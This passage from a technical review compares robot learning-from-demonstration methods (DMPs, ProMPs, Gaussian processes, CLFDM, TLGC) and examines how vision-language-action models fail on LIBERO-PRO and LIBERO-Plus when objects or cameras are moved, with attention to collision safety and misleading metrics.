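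Such repairs can bring back part of the original problem. *Dynamic via-points and improved spatial generalization for online trajectory planning* (2022) examines versions that rotate the demonstrated path towards the new goal and scale it by the ratio of the new start-to-goal distance to the demonstrated one. Moving the goal farther away along one axis therefore enlarges the motion along every axis. If a robot was shown how to move a cup 20 cm across a table with a 5 cm lift, it would lift the cup 20 cm on an 80 cm move, even if the table were flat and empty. The higher lift might be harmless in an open kitchen, but the cup could hit a shelf above the table.

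The original and corrected equations both eventually bring the hand to the goal. Some other motion models have similar convergence guarantees, but these guarantees do not limit the path the hand takes to get there.

### Which model extrapolates better

Researchers disagree about whether DMPs or ProMPs handle new targets better, largely because they have different targets in mind. Paraschos and colleagues object that a DMP quickly leaves the demonstrated distribution when its end point moves. *Kernelized Movement Primitives* (2017) says that DMPs can extrapolate and ProMPs cannot, because a ProMP stores positions in a fixed frame of reference. If the start and goal of a task both move one metre along the bench, a DMP's path shifts with them and keeps its shape, while a ProMP has to condition on targets a metre from its data. Recording positions relative to the object instead of the room would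 remove that difficulty, if the camera located the object correctly.

Via-point movement primitives combine the two approaches. Daab, Jaquier and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Learning of Full-Pose Via-Point Movement Primitives on Riemannian Manifolds*, write the path as a straight line from start to goal plus a learned shape:

path = start + φ × (goal − start) + shape(φ)

where φ runs from 0 to 1. The shape is a weighted sum of basis functions with a Gaussian over the weights, as in a ProMP. The computer can reach a new point by bending the straight line through it or by conditioning the shape. If it only moves the line's end from x = 0.12 m to x = −0.25 m, at the same final height, the cup's mid-path height stays at the demonstrated average and the hand does not go through the table. *Learning Via-Point Movement Primitives with Inter- and Extrapolation Capabilities* (2019), which introduced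 the model, reports better extrapolation than with either DMPs or ProMPs.

However, moving the line does not account for any demonstrated link between a cup's destination and the height it needs. If the second demonstration was higher because of a saucer on the right, a via-point primitive adapted this way would not lift the cup further as the saucers got taller towards the right. Conditioning the shape would restore the link, but also the risk of extending it too far.

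### Gaussian processes and when their variance is a warning

Gaussian-process regression avoids extending trends indefinitely. It estimates a quantity, such as mid-path height, from an input, such as the target's position. Paraschos and colleagues mention a system that uses it to adapt a library of DMPs to new situations. An engineer chooses a prior mean, which is the estimate in the absence of data, and a rule for how quickly each demonstration's influence fades with distance. A common rule makes the influence proportional to exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance between two inputs and ℓ is a length scale. This fading happens in space, whereas a ProMP's bumps cover stretches of time, so none of them fades as the target moves away.

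With the two cup demonstrations, a prior mean of 0.215 m, a prior standard deviation of 50 mm and a length scale of 5 cm, such a model estimates a height of 0.223 m at x = 0.13 m, with a standard deviation of 4 mm. This is close to the ProMP's result. At x = −0.25 m, seven length scales from the nearest demonstration, the demonstrations have practically no influence, so the estimate returns to the prior mean of 0.215 m and the standard deviation to 50 mm. The plan clears the table there because the engineer chose a prior mean above it. Many programs use a default prior mean of zero, and if height zero is the table top, the planned hand position is on the table surface.

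The rising standard deviation is the useful part. A ProMP's spread after conditioning does not rise with the target's distance, because the formula for the new covariance does not contain the target's value. In the cup example without a prior, the standard deviation of the mid-path height is zero at both the near and far targets. With the coffee robot's prior, it is 15 mm at both. A person who plotted the planned path with its uncertainty band would see nothing unusual about the path to x = −0.25 m.

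The only way to get a warning from a ProMP is to check the target's probability before conditioning, which the coffee experiment did not do. The target at x = 0.13 m is half a standard deviation from the average, and the one at x = −0.25 m is 18.5 standard deviations away. This check catches the bad plan, but with only two demonstrations it is also prone to false alarms. Without a prior, the two coffee demonstrations would have made almost every position off the line between them look extremely unlikely, including many where the robot, with its prior, poured without spilling.

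A Gaussian process's variance can also be misleading, because it depends on the length scale ℓ. In the cup example, increasing ℓ alone from 5 cm to 50 cm lowers the estimated height at x = −0.25 m to 4 mm above the table and reduces the standard deviation from 50 mm to 16 mm. The model now nearly extends the straight line again, with much less indication that the estimate may be wrong. Both versions pass exactly through the two demonstrations, which are too few to show which length scale is right. A rule whose influence does not fade at all, such as one that allows only straight lines, never returns to the prior mean, although its variance keeps growing.

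Once the length scale is fixed, the variance depends on where the demonstrations were, not on how high the hand went in them. It therefore measures how scarce the data are near a position, and it levels off far from the demonstrations. With the 5 cm length scale, the standard deviation is already 49 mm at x = 0, ten centimetres beyond the nearest demonstration, and it barely changes from there to x = −0.25 m. The variance also does not depend on anything missing from the input, so if the model receives only the cup's position, turning the handle towards an obstacle does not change it.

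The variance is a usable warning if the inputs include everything that may change, held-out demonstrations confirm that the model's errors grow about as fast as its stated uncertainty, and someone has set the alarm level with the available clearance in mind. In the 5 cm version, the bottom of a band extending three standard deviations either side of the mean is still 65 mm above the table at x = −0.25 m, so a program that rejected plans only when the band touched the table would accept this one. A 10 mm limit on the standard deviation would reject it and still allow the target at x = 0.13 m.

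## Four learning methods compared in 720 robot runs

In *Benchmark for Skill Learning from Demonstration*, Rana, Chen and colleagues (2019) trained four learning methods on the same demonstrations and compared them in 720 runs on a real robot arm. When the robot started farther from its target than usual, no method produced acceptable motions on every task. One method was mathematically guaranteed to reach the target, but the arm often hit the table when running it.

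### Tasks, demonstrators and ratings

Nine people at Georgia Tech taught a Sawyer arm by guiding it by hand. Three had never worked with a robot, three had worked with robots but never taught one this way, and three had. There were four tasks:

- reaching: touch a small circle on a block
- pushing: close the lid of a box
- pressing: push down one peg, then another
- writing: draw an S on a whiteboard

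Each person gave three demonstrations of writing and six of every other task, from three starting positions. They could repeat a demonstration until they were satisfied with it.

Each model learned from one person's demonstrations. The researchers trained the pressing models twice, once on the whole motion and once on two separate segments, which brought the number of task versions to five. With nine people and four methods, this made 180 models. Each model ran once from each of four new starting positions. S1 was well within the range of demonstrated starts. The other three were outside it, with S2 and S3 progressively farther from the target and S4 nearer to it. Unlike Conkey and Hermans, the researchers ran all the motions.

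Five crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then watched each video, which gave about 3,600 ratings. They rated their agreement with the statement "The robot efficiently and safely completed the goal(s) of the ..." from strongly disagree (0) to strongly agree (3). A run's score was the median of its five ratings, and a score of 2 or more counted as acceptable. Workers could also mark a run as incomplete, inefficient or unsafe.

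### Four ways to find a path from a new start

CLFDM, the method with the guarantee, learns a velocity for every position of the hand, so the robot can start anywhere and follow these velocities to the target. In the reaching task, the robot often took long, unpredictable paths from the two farther starts. The hand often struck the table without reaching the circle, and workers marked these runs incomplete and unsafe. In the writing task, the robot often drew a long L instead of an S.

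CLFDM also cannot learn a path that crosses itself or doubles back, because it has only one velocity per position. A hand that presses a peg and lifts off again passes through the same point in two directions, so CLFDM's ratings for pressing were much lower when it learned the whole motion at once than when it learned the two segments separately.

ProMP, the model behind the coffee robot, adapts an average trajectory to the new starting position. It often drew jagged curves from the farther starts and illegible ones from the nearer start. In the pressing task, it sometimes added jerky or unnecessary movements when it started far from the pegs.

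TpGMM, a task-parameterised Gaussian mixture model, estimates the average and spread of the demonstrations at each moment. It steers the hand firmly towards the average where the demonstrations agree and loosely where they vary. From S3 and S4, it often made extra motions and pressed neither peg. Occasionally it made the whole pressing motion in the air above them. In some pushing runs, it drove the lid past the closed position and dislodged the box.

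ProMP and TpGMM both model the motion as a function of time. At time zero, the modelled hand position is roughly where the demonstrations began. This probably explains why, in the writing task, the robot often moved backwards from S4 before it started to draw.

TLGC, a geometric method described by Ahmadzadeh and Chernova (2018) in *Trajectory-Based Skill Learning Using Generalized Cylinders*, fits a tube around the demonstrations, with their average path as its centre line. The robot's hand then keeps the same relative distance between the centre line and the tube wall. If the hand starts 3 cm from the centre line and the wall is 6 cm from the line in that direction, the hand stays halfway to the wall throughout, so it is 0.5 cm off centre where the wall is 1 cm from the line. If the hand starts outside the tube, the computer first bends the tube to fit the new start, preserving the tube's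 shape as far as possible. This suits the S task, where shape matters most. But keeping a relative distance does not pull the hand to an exact point, and in the reaching task the robot often stopped slightly short of the circle.

### Results for the nearer and farther starts

Ratings generally fell as the starting position moved away from the target, most clearly in writing and reaching. TLGC was the only method that produced good writing from every starting position, but it was the worst at reaching, where its results were often unacceptable. The ProMP was the most consistent on tasks that depended mainly on the final position.

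Starting nearer the target did not always help the time-dependent methods, ProMP and TpGMM. From S4, which is close to the target but outside the range of demonstrated starts, they generally did worse than CLFDM and TLGC, which were acceptable on every task.

Models taught by the most experienced group of demonstrators received higher ratings than those taught by the least experienced (p < 0.05), and workers called the novices' robots inefficient more often. Each group had only three people, so one unusually good or bad teacher could account for much of the difference.

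Each average for a method, task and starting position comes from nine videos, one per demonstrator. That is enough to notice a method that often goes wrong, but not one that is occasionally dangerous. Rana and colleagues gave each method a single set of parameters for all tasks because they reasoned that a factory with novice users couldn't tune every task separately. They adjusted these parameters by hand on a handwriting dataset and some of the robot demonstrations. Tuning the methods for each task might change their ranking.

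The safety judgements are weaker evidence than the task failures. A crowd worker can see a hand strike a table but can't measure the force or tell whether a joint is near its limit. The wording on the form was only that the robot "acted in an unsafe manner", so one worker may have thought of damage to the box and another of injury to a bystander. The main question also combined efficiency, safety and completion, and the median can hide a minority's concerns. If two workers strongly disagreed because the motion looked dangerous and the other three gave it 2, 3 and 3, the run would still count as acceptable.

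### Why a motion that must reach its goal can hit the table

A reaching motion is globally asymptotically stable if the robot reaches its goal from any initial state (*Stable Motion Primitives via Imitation and Contrastive Learning*, 2023). *Learning control Lyapunov function to ensure stability* (2014) introduced CLFDM, which achieves this by adding a correction to the velocities it learns from the demonstrations.

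The proof uses a Lyapunov function V, which assigns a number to every position x of the hand. If x* is the goal and f(x) the commanded velocity, Binny, Anand and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Stable Neural Network Dynamical Systems for Robot Motion Planning*, give the condition as

V(x*) = 0, and at every other position V(x) > 0 and dV/dt = ∇V(x) · f(x) < 0

V is like height in a bowl with the goal at the bottom. The hand always moves downhill, so it ends up at the goal. For this to hold from every starting point, V must also grow without limit as the distance from the goal increases.

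Here is an invented motion that meets the condition and still hits a table. A robot has to press a button 10 cm above the table top. Its hand starts 40 cm to the left of the button, at the same height. Let x and y be the hand's horizontal and vertical position relative to the button, in centimetres, and let the learned velocities, in centimetres per second, be

dx/dt = −x − 2y

dy/dt = 2x − y

Take V = x² + y², the squared distance to the button. Then

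dV/dt = 2x(−x − 2y) + 2y(2x − y) = −2(x² + y²)

This is negative everywhere except at the button, so the hand gets closer to the button at every instant. But it follows a spiral that first swings downwards. After about 0.15 seconds, the hand reaches the table top, still 33 cm to the left of the button and descending at 56 cm per second. The calculated path goes more than 10 cm below the surface before rising to the button.

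The real hand stops when it hits the table, and the guarantee fails because its proof assumes that the hand can always move at the commanded velocity. A single collision can therefore make a run both unsafe and incomplete, as workers often judged CLFDM's reaching runs to be. In the published version of the study, Rana and colleagues warn that methods of this kind "cannot ensure safety or efficiency". A straight path is no safer in principle, because it also satisfies the condition even when a mug is in the way.

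Other methods that guarantee the robot reaches its goal have the same gap. *Movement Primitives in Robotics* describes one that starts with a simple system that always reaches its goal, then warps space until the system's paths match the demonstrations. The warped system still reaches the goal, but the warp does not account for obstacles, such as a table, outside the demonstrated region.

Engineers need a separate condition to rule out the collision. Binny and colleagues use a barrier function B, which is zero or negative at the permitted starts and positive inside the obstacle. The motion must not increase B near the boundary, where B is zero, so a hand that starts outside the obstacle can't enter it. If B is the hand's depth below the table top, the spiral fails this test because B is rising at 56 cm per second when the hand touches the table.

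Their method trains the velocities together with V and B, then checks the conditions at randomly chosen positions. In their tests, these checks gave at least 99% confidence that the conditions held at 99% or more of positions in the workspace. The conditions may still fail at the remaining positions. An engineer also has to describe the obstacles in advance, and the obstacles must not move.

### Why mean squared error misled

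Testing 180 models on a robot takes a lot of work, so researchers often use mean squared error (MSE) instead, which is the average squared distance between the robot's path and the demonstrated one. Rana and colleagues had each model reproduce the demonstrations from their original starting positions, aligned the paths to remove differences in speed, and calculated the MSE. For each task, they ranked the four methods by MSE and by the crowd's ratings, and the two rankings often differed.

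In the writing task, all four methods did well on MSE, but only TLGC usually drew an S. Workers cared more about the letter's shape than its exact position, whereas MSE measures position. A perfect S drawn 2 cm too far to the right has an MSE of about 4 cm², while a jagged line that is always half a centimetre to one side or the other of the demonstrated S has an MSE of 0.25 cm².

In the pushing task, the methods differed in MSE, but workers hardly cared about these differences. All the methods usually closed the lid and received high ratings. Workers paid little attention to how the robot approached the lid, while MSE was calculated over the whole path, so the methods that copied the path most closely scored best.

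Squared error also doesn't account for direction, which matters for safety. A fingertip that passes 1 cm too high has the same error as one that passes 1 cm too low, though only the low one may scrape the table. The paths that Rana and colleagues scored also began where the demonstrations began, so their MSE could not include mistakes that arise only from new starting points. Their comparison shows that MSE can mislead, but it ranks only four methods on each task and gives no correlation coefficient, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

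Error can predict success better when it is measured at the right moments and in the right positions. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared 27 simulated policies in *Critical Interval MSE*. The rank correlation between MSE and success was −0.61, where −1 would mean that a lower error always went with more successes. The correlation improved to −0.87 when they counted only the moments when accuracy decides the outcome, such as the grasp, and allowed for small timing differences and the way the robot smooths its actions. With objects placed outside the area covered in training, the correlation was −0.77 for ordinary MSE and −0.88 for the new measure.

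Unlike Rana and colleagues' MSE, this second test used held-out demonstrations from the new object positions, so it is less helpful to a developer who has none from those positions. A developer who does have them could train on them.

A policy can have low error on held-out demonstrations and still fail almost every time it runs. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026), Cowling made 930 runs with four types of policy on a low-cost arm that had to pick up a ball. The version with the lowest error succeeded in 3 of 110 runs. In 96% of its runs, the arm never left its resting position. Held-out demonstrations can't contain this failure because the demonstrator always moved. When Cowling removed the idle moments before the first movement from the training recordings, success in matched models rose from 2 of 40 runs to 34 of 70. The error measurements had not predicted this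 improvement. The comparison between policy types is somewhat uneven because Cowling measured their errors over different lengths of time. In *WorldToken* (2026), by contrast, lower error generally went with higher success across 50 simulated policies.

Cowling's data also include the distance from each test position to the nearest training position. For policies trained on 12 demonstrations, success tended to fall as that distance increased (rank correlation −0.53). With 200 demonstrations, every test position was within 11 mm of a training position, and the pattern disappeared. There were only ten test positions, and the farthest ball was partly out of the camera's view, so distance may not have been the cause.

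### What later comparisons measured

Later comparisons record more specific outcomes instead of overall impressions. In *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity*, Abbas, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested 281 policies in about 1,700 runs on a real robot. A five-fingered hand had to pull a network cable out of one socket and plug it into another. They recorded the furthest stage the robot completed: closing on the connector, pulling it out or plugging it in. They also tried 67 measures that don't require a robot. Only five reliably tracked successful insertion, and only within one family of policies. All five describe how short, direct and smooth the predicted path is.

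These categories show more clearly where a task went wrong, but like the coffee test's scoring, they don't distinguish a harmless miss from a damaging one. Cowling's labels, such as "never started" and "grip failed", have the same limitation. Neither study has an equivalent of the "unsafe" box that Rana and colleagues' workers could tick.

*Learning from Demonstrations Meets Symbolic Control* (Kumar, Anand and colleagues, 2026) counted collisions directly in 300 trials on a simulated arm. It compared two ways of correcting learned motions as they ran. The motions, like CLFDM's, assigned a velocity to every position. With a filter that combined a Lyapunov condition with a barrier condition, the arm collided in 18% of trials and completed the task in 65.7%. With a supervisor that checked each command against a precomputed set of safe states, it never collided and completed the task in 95.7%.

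The filter collided in 54 of the 217 trials that contained obstacles, or about one in four, so the percentage across all trials understates the problem. These collisions happened even though the filter included a barrier condition. The filter sometimes could not satisfy all its conditions at once, so the researchers had let it relax the barrier condition. They also kept its original tuning, and different settings might have worked better.

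The supervisor's guarantee holds only if the obstacle map matches the real scene and the robot follows commands to within a stated error. The guarantee covers the position of the hand but not the arm's joints, and in some of the supervisor's 13 failed trials the arm exceeded a joint limit.

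## Large vision-language-action models when objects are moved

Large pretrained models still have trouble when objects are in positions they were not trained on. In *HABILIS Brain 0*, Pahk, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested a vision-language-action model that completed 99.55% of its runs on a standard simulated benchmark. It completed 93% when the instructions were reworded and 18% when objects had exchanged places.

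There was some reason to hope that large vision-language-action models would cope better with moved objects. Engineers pretrain them on large collections of images, text and robot recordings, then fine-tune them on a few dozen demonstrations of each new task. The models also receive new camera images as the arm moves, so in principle they could steer the hand to a cup wherever it stood.

### LIBERO and its two altered versions

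Most of the evidence comes from *LIBERO* (2023), a set of 130 simulated household tasks introduced for research on robots that keep learning new skills. A robot arm performs tasks such as putting groceries in a basket, turning on a stove or placing a bowl on a cabinet. Each task comes with 50 human demonstrations. Developers usually test on four groups of ten tasks (Spatial, Object, Goal and Long) and run each task from 50 starting states, for a total of 2,000 runs.

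Scores above 95% on LIBERO are now common. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) argued that such scores show little, because the test tasks repeat the training tasks with the objects shifted too slightly for a person to notice. *APT* (2026), which reports 96.1% for its own model, also treats LIBERO mainly as a test of in-distribution performance.

Zhou and colleagues therefore built LIBERO-PRO, which alters the tasks in one respect at a time. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does much the same with 10,030 altered tasks.

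| What changes | LIBERO-PRO | LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Object positions | Two to four objects exchange places; in extra tests, the object to pick up moves 7–35 cm | The target object moves and turns, or unfamiliar objects join the scene |
| Object appearance | Colour, texture or size | – |
| Instruction | Rewording | Rewording, including longer and more indirect descriptions |
| Task | A different target or goal | – |
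| Surroundings | A different table | Lighting, and the textures of room and table |
| Camera | – | Up to twice as far away, swung 15–75° around the scene, or turned by 2–10° |
| Arm's starting pose | – | Joint angles differ by 0.1–0.5 (presumably radians, so about 6–29°) |
| Image quality | – | Blur and other noise |

The position tests in LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus differ in difficulty. When LIBERO-PRO swaps objects, a different object may end up where the target used to be, so a robot that reaches for the old spot can pick up the wrong object. LIBERO-Plus moves the target but preserves any relation the instruction mentions, such as a bowl being next to the cookie box. It also combines results for added objects and moved targets into one "layout" score.

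### Results by type of change

The table gives success rates on LIBERO-PRO in percent, averaged over the four groups of tasks, with the newest models first. The figures come from Pahk and colleagues and from *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026). The top row is a special case because Singh and Kanjilal trained their model on rearranged scenes. The most common reference model in these studies is π0.5, a 3.3-billion-parameter model from the company Physical Intelligence.

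| Model | Reworded instruction | Changed appearance | Moved objects | Changed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RageVLA (2026) | 93 | 72 | 59 | 52 |
| HABILIS Brain 0 (2026) | 93 | 72 | 18 | 21 |
| SimVLA (2026) | 99 | 82 | 8 | 6 |
| π0.5 (2025) | 96 | 96 | 21 | 1 |
| π0 (2024) | 91 | 91 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenVLA (2024) | 97 | 93 | 0 | 0 |

Rewording an instruction or recolouring a bowl doesn't change the correct movement. Singh and Kanjilal point out that a model that simply replays its training paths will therefore score well on both tests. This means an overall average can be misleading. OpenVLA averaged 52%, although it solved none of the tests with moved objects or changed tasks.

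The last column is less reliable than the others because of a fault in the benchmark's software. The usual program takes the instruction from the task's file name, which stays the same when the task changes, so a policy may receive the old instruction but be scored on the new goal. In an independent rerun that Singh and Kanjilal cite, π0.5 scored 4% on changed tasks with the file-name instruction and 26% with the correct one. The fault does not explain the failures with moved objects, where the original instruction is still correct.

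Recent models do much better overall on LIBERO-Plus than earlier ones, but their success varies with what is changed. *ΔWAM* (October 2026) reports a success rate of 87.8% across all the changes. Its model succeeded in 96.2% of runs with altered starting poses, but in only 60.9% with altered camera views and 58.4% with altered layouts. The model in *APT*, from June, did better with altered layouts (80.1%) than with altered starting poses (63.1%). In the original tests by Fei and colleagues, π0 fell from 94.2% on ordinary LIBERO to 70.4% with altered layouts, 15.8% with altered camera views and 6.6% with altered starting poses.

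π0 scored 70% on altered layouts but zero on LIBERO-PRO's exchanges, partly because the layout score combines an easy test with a hard one. When Fei and colleagues separated the two, adding unfamiliar objects hardly affected π0 and several other models, but moving the target sharply reduced their success.

### How far an object can move

Singh and Kanjilal also ran the LIBERO-PRO tests in which only the object to be picked up is moved, by set distances in either the x or y direction. They tested π0.5 and RageVLA on the same 200 runs at each distance, which gives a margin of error of up to 7 percentage points. The table shows success rates in percent for x, then y.

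| Displacement | π0.5 | RageVLA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 96.5 |
| 7 cm | 91 / 92 | 98 / 99.5 |
| 14 cm | 59.5 / 61 | 88 / 94 |
| 21 cm | 39.5 / 18.5 | 90.5 / 83.5 |
| 28 cm | 10.5 / 7 | 86.5 / 49.5 |
| 35 cm | 0 / 0 | 44.5 / 26 |

In half of the runs at 35 cm, no policy could have succeeded, because the arm could not reach the object, the basket was no longer on the table, or the scene would not load. In the other half, RageVLA succeeded in 83% of runs along x and 52% along y, and π0.5 still never succeeded.

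Older models failed at smaller displacements. Zhou and colleagues measured displacement in undefined units, which Singh and Kanjilal converted to centimeters using the benchmark's files. By this conversion, the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 dropped to zero beyond 14 cm, and that of π0.5 beyond 28 cm.

The coffee robot, with a far smaller model and two demonstrations, poured cleanly at positions all over a sheet 59 cm long. The tasks are too different to compare success rates directly, but it is relevant that the coffee robot's model received the target's position as coordinates, while π0.5 has to extract it from images. Nothing in π0.5's training requires it to do so if the object is always in the same place.

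### When the camera or the robot moves

Moving a robot's base 10 cm to the left shifts everything on the table 10 cm to the right relative to the robot. The correct movement changes, but the picture from a fixed camera barely does, except that the arm appears somewhere else. Knocking the camera shifts the whole picture without changing the correct movement.

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Pose-Robust Few-Shot Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested the effects of moving the camera and the robot's base on versions of π0.5. In simulation, a version fine-tuned on 50 demonstrations per task succeeded in 84.5% of runs with nothing moved. Success fell to 67.5% when the camera was moved by 5–10 cm and turned by up to 10° about each axis, and to 63% when the base was moved by 5–10 cm and turned by up to 15°. With both changes together, it fell to 44.5%, compared with the roughly 50% expected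 if their effects were independent. That difference is within the margin of error, but Fei and colleagues found the same tendency in 2,000 repeated trials with pairs of other changes.

LIBERO understates the harm of moving a robot's base. The simulator reports the hand's position in room coordinates, so the policy receives the correct position even after the base has moved. A real robot calculates the hand's position from its joint angles and an assumed base position, which is wrong once the base has moved. With the publicly released version of π0.5, the largest base shifts lowered the success rate by 10.5 percentage points under LIBERO's convention and by 22 when Li and colleagues made the simulated robot report the position a real robot would calculate.

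They then tested a real UR5e arm on four tasks, with 50 demonstrations of each and 20 trials per task and condition. To imitate a moved base, they shifted the table, objects and camera together 8 cm to the side and 6 cm away from the arm. Success fell from 92.5% to 40%. It was 60% when only the camera moved and 30% with both changes. Success fell more on tasks that needed more precision. Averaged over the three changed conditions, the robot still put a lemon in a basket 63% of the time but put a slice of toast in a toaster only 28% of the time. The toaster had stood in the same spot in every demonstration, and in almost every trial with a shifted base, the arm reached for the slot's old position.

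Their remedy corrects the policy's inputs without changing its design. At the start of a run, the computer compares the view from a depth camera with an earlier picture of the empty table and with the arm's known shape and joint angles to calculate how far the camera and base have moved. It then converts the image and coordinates to what they would have been before the move. On the real robot, this correction raised the average success rate under the three conditions from 43.3% to 70%, and to 80% when they also fine-tuned the policy on imperfectly corrected images.

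A bad correction could send the arm to the wrong place, so the software rejects any estimate that implies the base has left the floor. In 240 simulated starts, 41 estimates were off by more than 2 cm or 1.5°, and the software rejected 23 of them.

### Recalling a path or locating an object

Zhou and colleagues, Fei and colleagues, and Singh and Kanjilal propose much the same explanation for these failures. They suggest that the policy recalls a trained trajectory instead of locating the object. Each LIBERO task has 50 demonstrations in almost the same layout, so the rules "move to the can" and "move to this spot on the table" fit the data equally well. Only demonstrations with the can moved elsewhere would distinguish the two rules, and the training set contains none.

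Zhou and colleagues tested whether the arm was repeating memorized motions by changing a task in which it puts a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When they replaced the bottle with a can of alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle without replacing it, the hand closed where the bottle usually stood. When the instruction was a string of random letters, the arm followed nearly the same path as before. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT, a refined version of OpenVLA, a blank instruction, its success on the Object tasks hardly changed. When they asked models for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the arm usually reached for the original object.

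He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, tested the idea on a real arm. A diffusion policy produces a chunk of actions by starting from random numbers and removing the noise in steps, and π0.5 generates its actions by a related method. They recorded 30 demonstrations of grasping a cup at evenly spaced positions, leaving out a square in the middle of the workspace. They then put the cup between the demonstrated positions, in the empty square and out of the fixed camera's view, and measured how closely each planned chunk copied a demonstration:

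similarity = 1 − (distance from the new path to the nearest demonstrated path) / (distance between that path and the second nearest)

A score of 1 means an exact copy, and 0.5 means a path halfway between two demonstrations. When the cup was between demonstrated positions, the policy almost exactly reproduced one of the demonstrated sequences, usually that of a neighbouring position. Interpolation would have given scores well below 1. The policy copied a demonstrated sequence almost exactly even when the researchers replaced the fixed camera's image with a photograph of a cat or a dog.

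He and colleagues conclude that the policy works like a lookup table: it finds the training image most like the current one and repeats the actions that went with it. They then built an actual lookup table. It completed the task from every demonstrated position, as the diffusion policy did, and took about 0.009 seconds per decision instead of 2.65. (The table can also raise an alarm when no stored image is similar enough, which makes it a simple failure detector.)

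This experiment used one task, one arm and 30 demonstrations, and the policy had no broad pretraining on robot data. He and colleagues suggest that much larger datasets may lead to real generalisation. The score compares the shapes of paths and doesn't measure whether the robot grasped the cup.

Pure recall does not explain every result. π0.5 picked up an object 14 cm from its old position in about 60% of runs. A path that ended at the old position would have missed the object, so the model must adjust its reach to some extent. The policies also depend on camera images. When Fei and colleagues blacked out every camera, success fell almost to zero, though three models still succeeded in 43–67% of runs when only the fixed camera was blacked out. The drop with every camera blacked out rules out a fixed sequence of movements, but not a lookup table, which would also need images to find its entry.

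Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt*, fine-tuned π0.5 on a single demonstration and then let it practise by trial and error. At one difficult moment they examined closely, the policy succeeded with an action far from anything it had produced before practising. A lookup table of demonstrations could not have supplied that action. But practice around the usual positions did not teach the policy to find objects elsewhere. On five tasks, it succeeded in 88.7% of runs with the usual layout and in none after two objects swapped places.

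Recall therefore describes OpenVLA and π0 well, at least on LIBERO. It seems to describe π0.5 only partly, since that model can adjust somewhat near the familiar position but loses this ability over the next 20 cm or so. A failed reach also doesn't show which part of a model is at fault. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) attributes its own model's weakness to the part that generates movements, which adapts poorly to unfamiliar placements even when another part has interpreted the instruction.

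### Varied layouts and explicit positions

One remedy is to train on objects in many places. Fei and colleagues generated over 20,000 successful trajectories with the kinds of changes that LIBERO-Plus tests, and fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on them. Success rose from 68.7% to 77.6% with altered layouts and from 21.7% to 30.3% with altered starting poses. Both gains were modest compared with the rise from 55.6% to 92.8% with altered cameras.

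Singh and Kanjilal went further and rearranged almost every training scene. Their program cuts each human demonstration into phases, such as approaching a can or carrying it, and records the hand's movement relative to the object. It then moves the objects and fixtures, often to random positions anywhere within reach, and shifts the recorded movement with them. If the hand came down on the can from 10 cm above, it does the same at the can's new position. The program simulates each new movement and keeps only those that complete the task, which gave 132,610 training trajectories.

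They also changed the policy's input. A separate network finds the objects in the camera image and passes the policy a list of their types, positions and orientations. On new layouts, this network found 99.5% of the objects, with a median position error of 2.7 mm. The whole system has 0.21 billion parameters, about a fifteenth of π0.5's size. Tripling the size of its action-generating part hardly improved the overall score.

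To check that the policy used these positions, Singh and Kanjilal gave each listed object another object's coordinates but left the camera images unchanged. In LIBERO's original layouts, where a recalled path would have worked, success fell from 96.5% to 21.5%. The drop is good evidence that the policy acts on the listed positions, but it also shows a new way to fail, since a detector that reports the wrong coordinates will send the hand to the wrong place.

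The researchers did not test the varied layouts and the object list separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed. They trained the detector on exact labels from the simulator, and it recognises only LIBERO's objects. They have not tried the system on a real robot. They also did not vary the objects' appearance in training, and RageVLA succeeded in only 45% of runs on the Long tasks when appearance changed.

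Most of the moved positions in these tests were within the area where the training program could place objects. RageVLA's gains therefore come largely from a wider demonstrated region, and they don't show what it would do beyond that region. (Policies designed to extrapolate take a different approach.)

Practice can also widen the region. Kowshik and colleagues moved objects by up to 20 cm and found that a policy trained on one demonstration did much worse than one trained on 50. Gradually widening the range of starting positions during practice closed most of that gap without further demonstrations. On a real robot, such practice would involve many failed reaches towards objects in unfamiliar places.

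Two other remedies leave the training scenes unchanged. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Afford-VLA*, trained a model to mark the part of the image where the hand should make contact and to use that region when generating actions. The model scored 97.4% on LIBERO and 78.1% on LIBERO-Plus, below the 84.6% that *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* reports for π0.5. *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) retrieves stored trajectories and adjusts them to the current image. This raised success with altered cameras from 80.2% to 88.4%, but added only 0.3 percentage points with altered starting poses.

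ASPIRE, a different kind of system that Singh and Kanjilal describe for comparison, already copes with exchanged objects. A large language model writes and debugs a program for each task, using separate software to locate objects and plan movements. With its strongest language model, ASPIRE nearly always succeeded on LIBERO-PRO's moved objects and changed tasks. A simpler version took roughly an hour and $12–18 to write each task's program. ASPIRE used depth images and its own test layouts, so its scores are not directly comparable with the others.

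### Collisions and force

All these scores record only whether the robot completed the task. Zhou and colleagues count a run as successful if the goal condition holds at any moment before time runs out, so a run that knocks over a bottle on the way to the basket can count as a success.

Swapped objects are a worrying case because another object now occupies the old position. A hand that comes down where a low can used to stand may hit a tall bottle at the speed and height that suited the can. The arm picked up the soup instead of the salad dressing, which shows that a hand can reach the wrong object, but the benchmark scores do not measure how often it struck one or how hard.

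If failed runs are more dangerous than successful ones here, as they were in *SafeManip*, a fall in success from 99.55% to 18% would mean many more dangerous contacts. But the increase could be small if many failures are harmless, such as a robot grasping at air far from any object.

Researchers could measure the safety of these motions without new scenes by applying Fan and colleagues' limits on contact force and on disturbing other objects to runs in LIBERO-PRO's altered layouts. Li and colleagues ran their real-robot trials with speed and workspace limits and an emergency stop, but they too scored each trial only as a success or a failure. When the arm reached for where the toaster's slot had been, it got the same score whether it dropped the toast on the table or drove it into the toaster's side.

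## A policy built to extrapolate and a forecast of where it will fail

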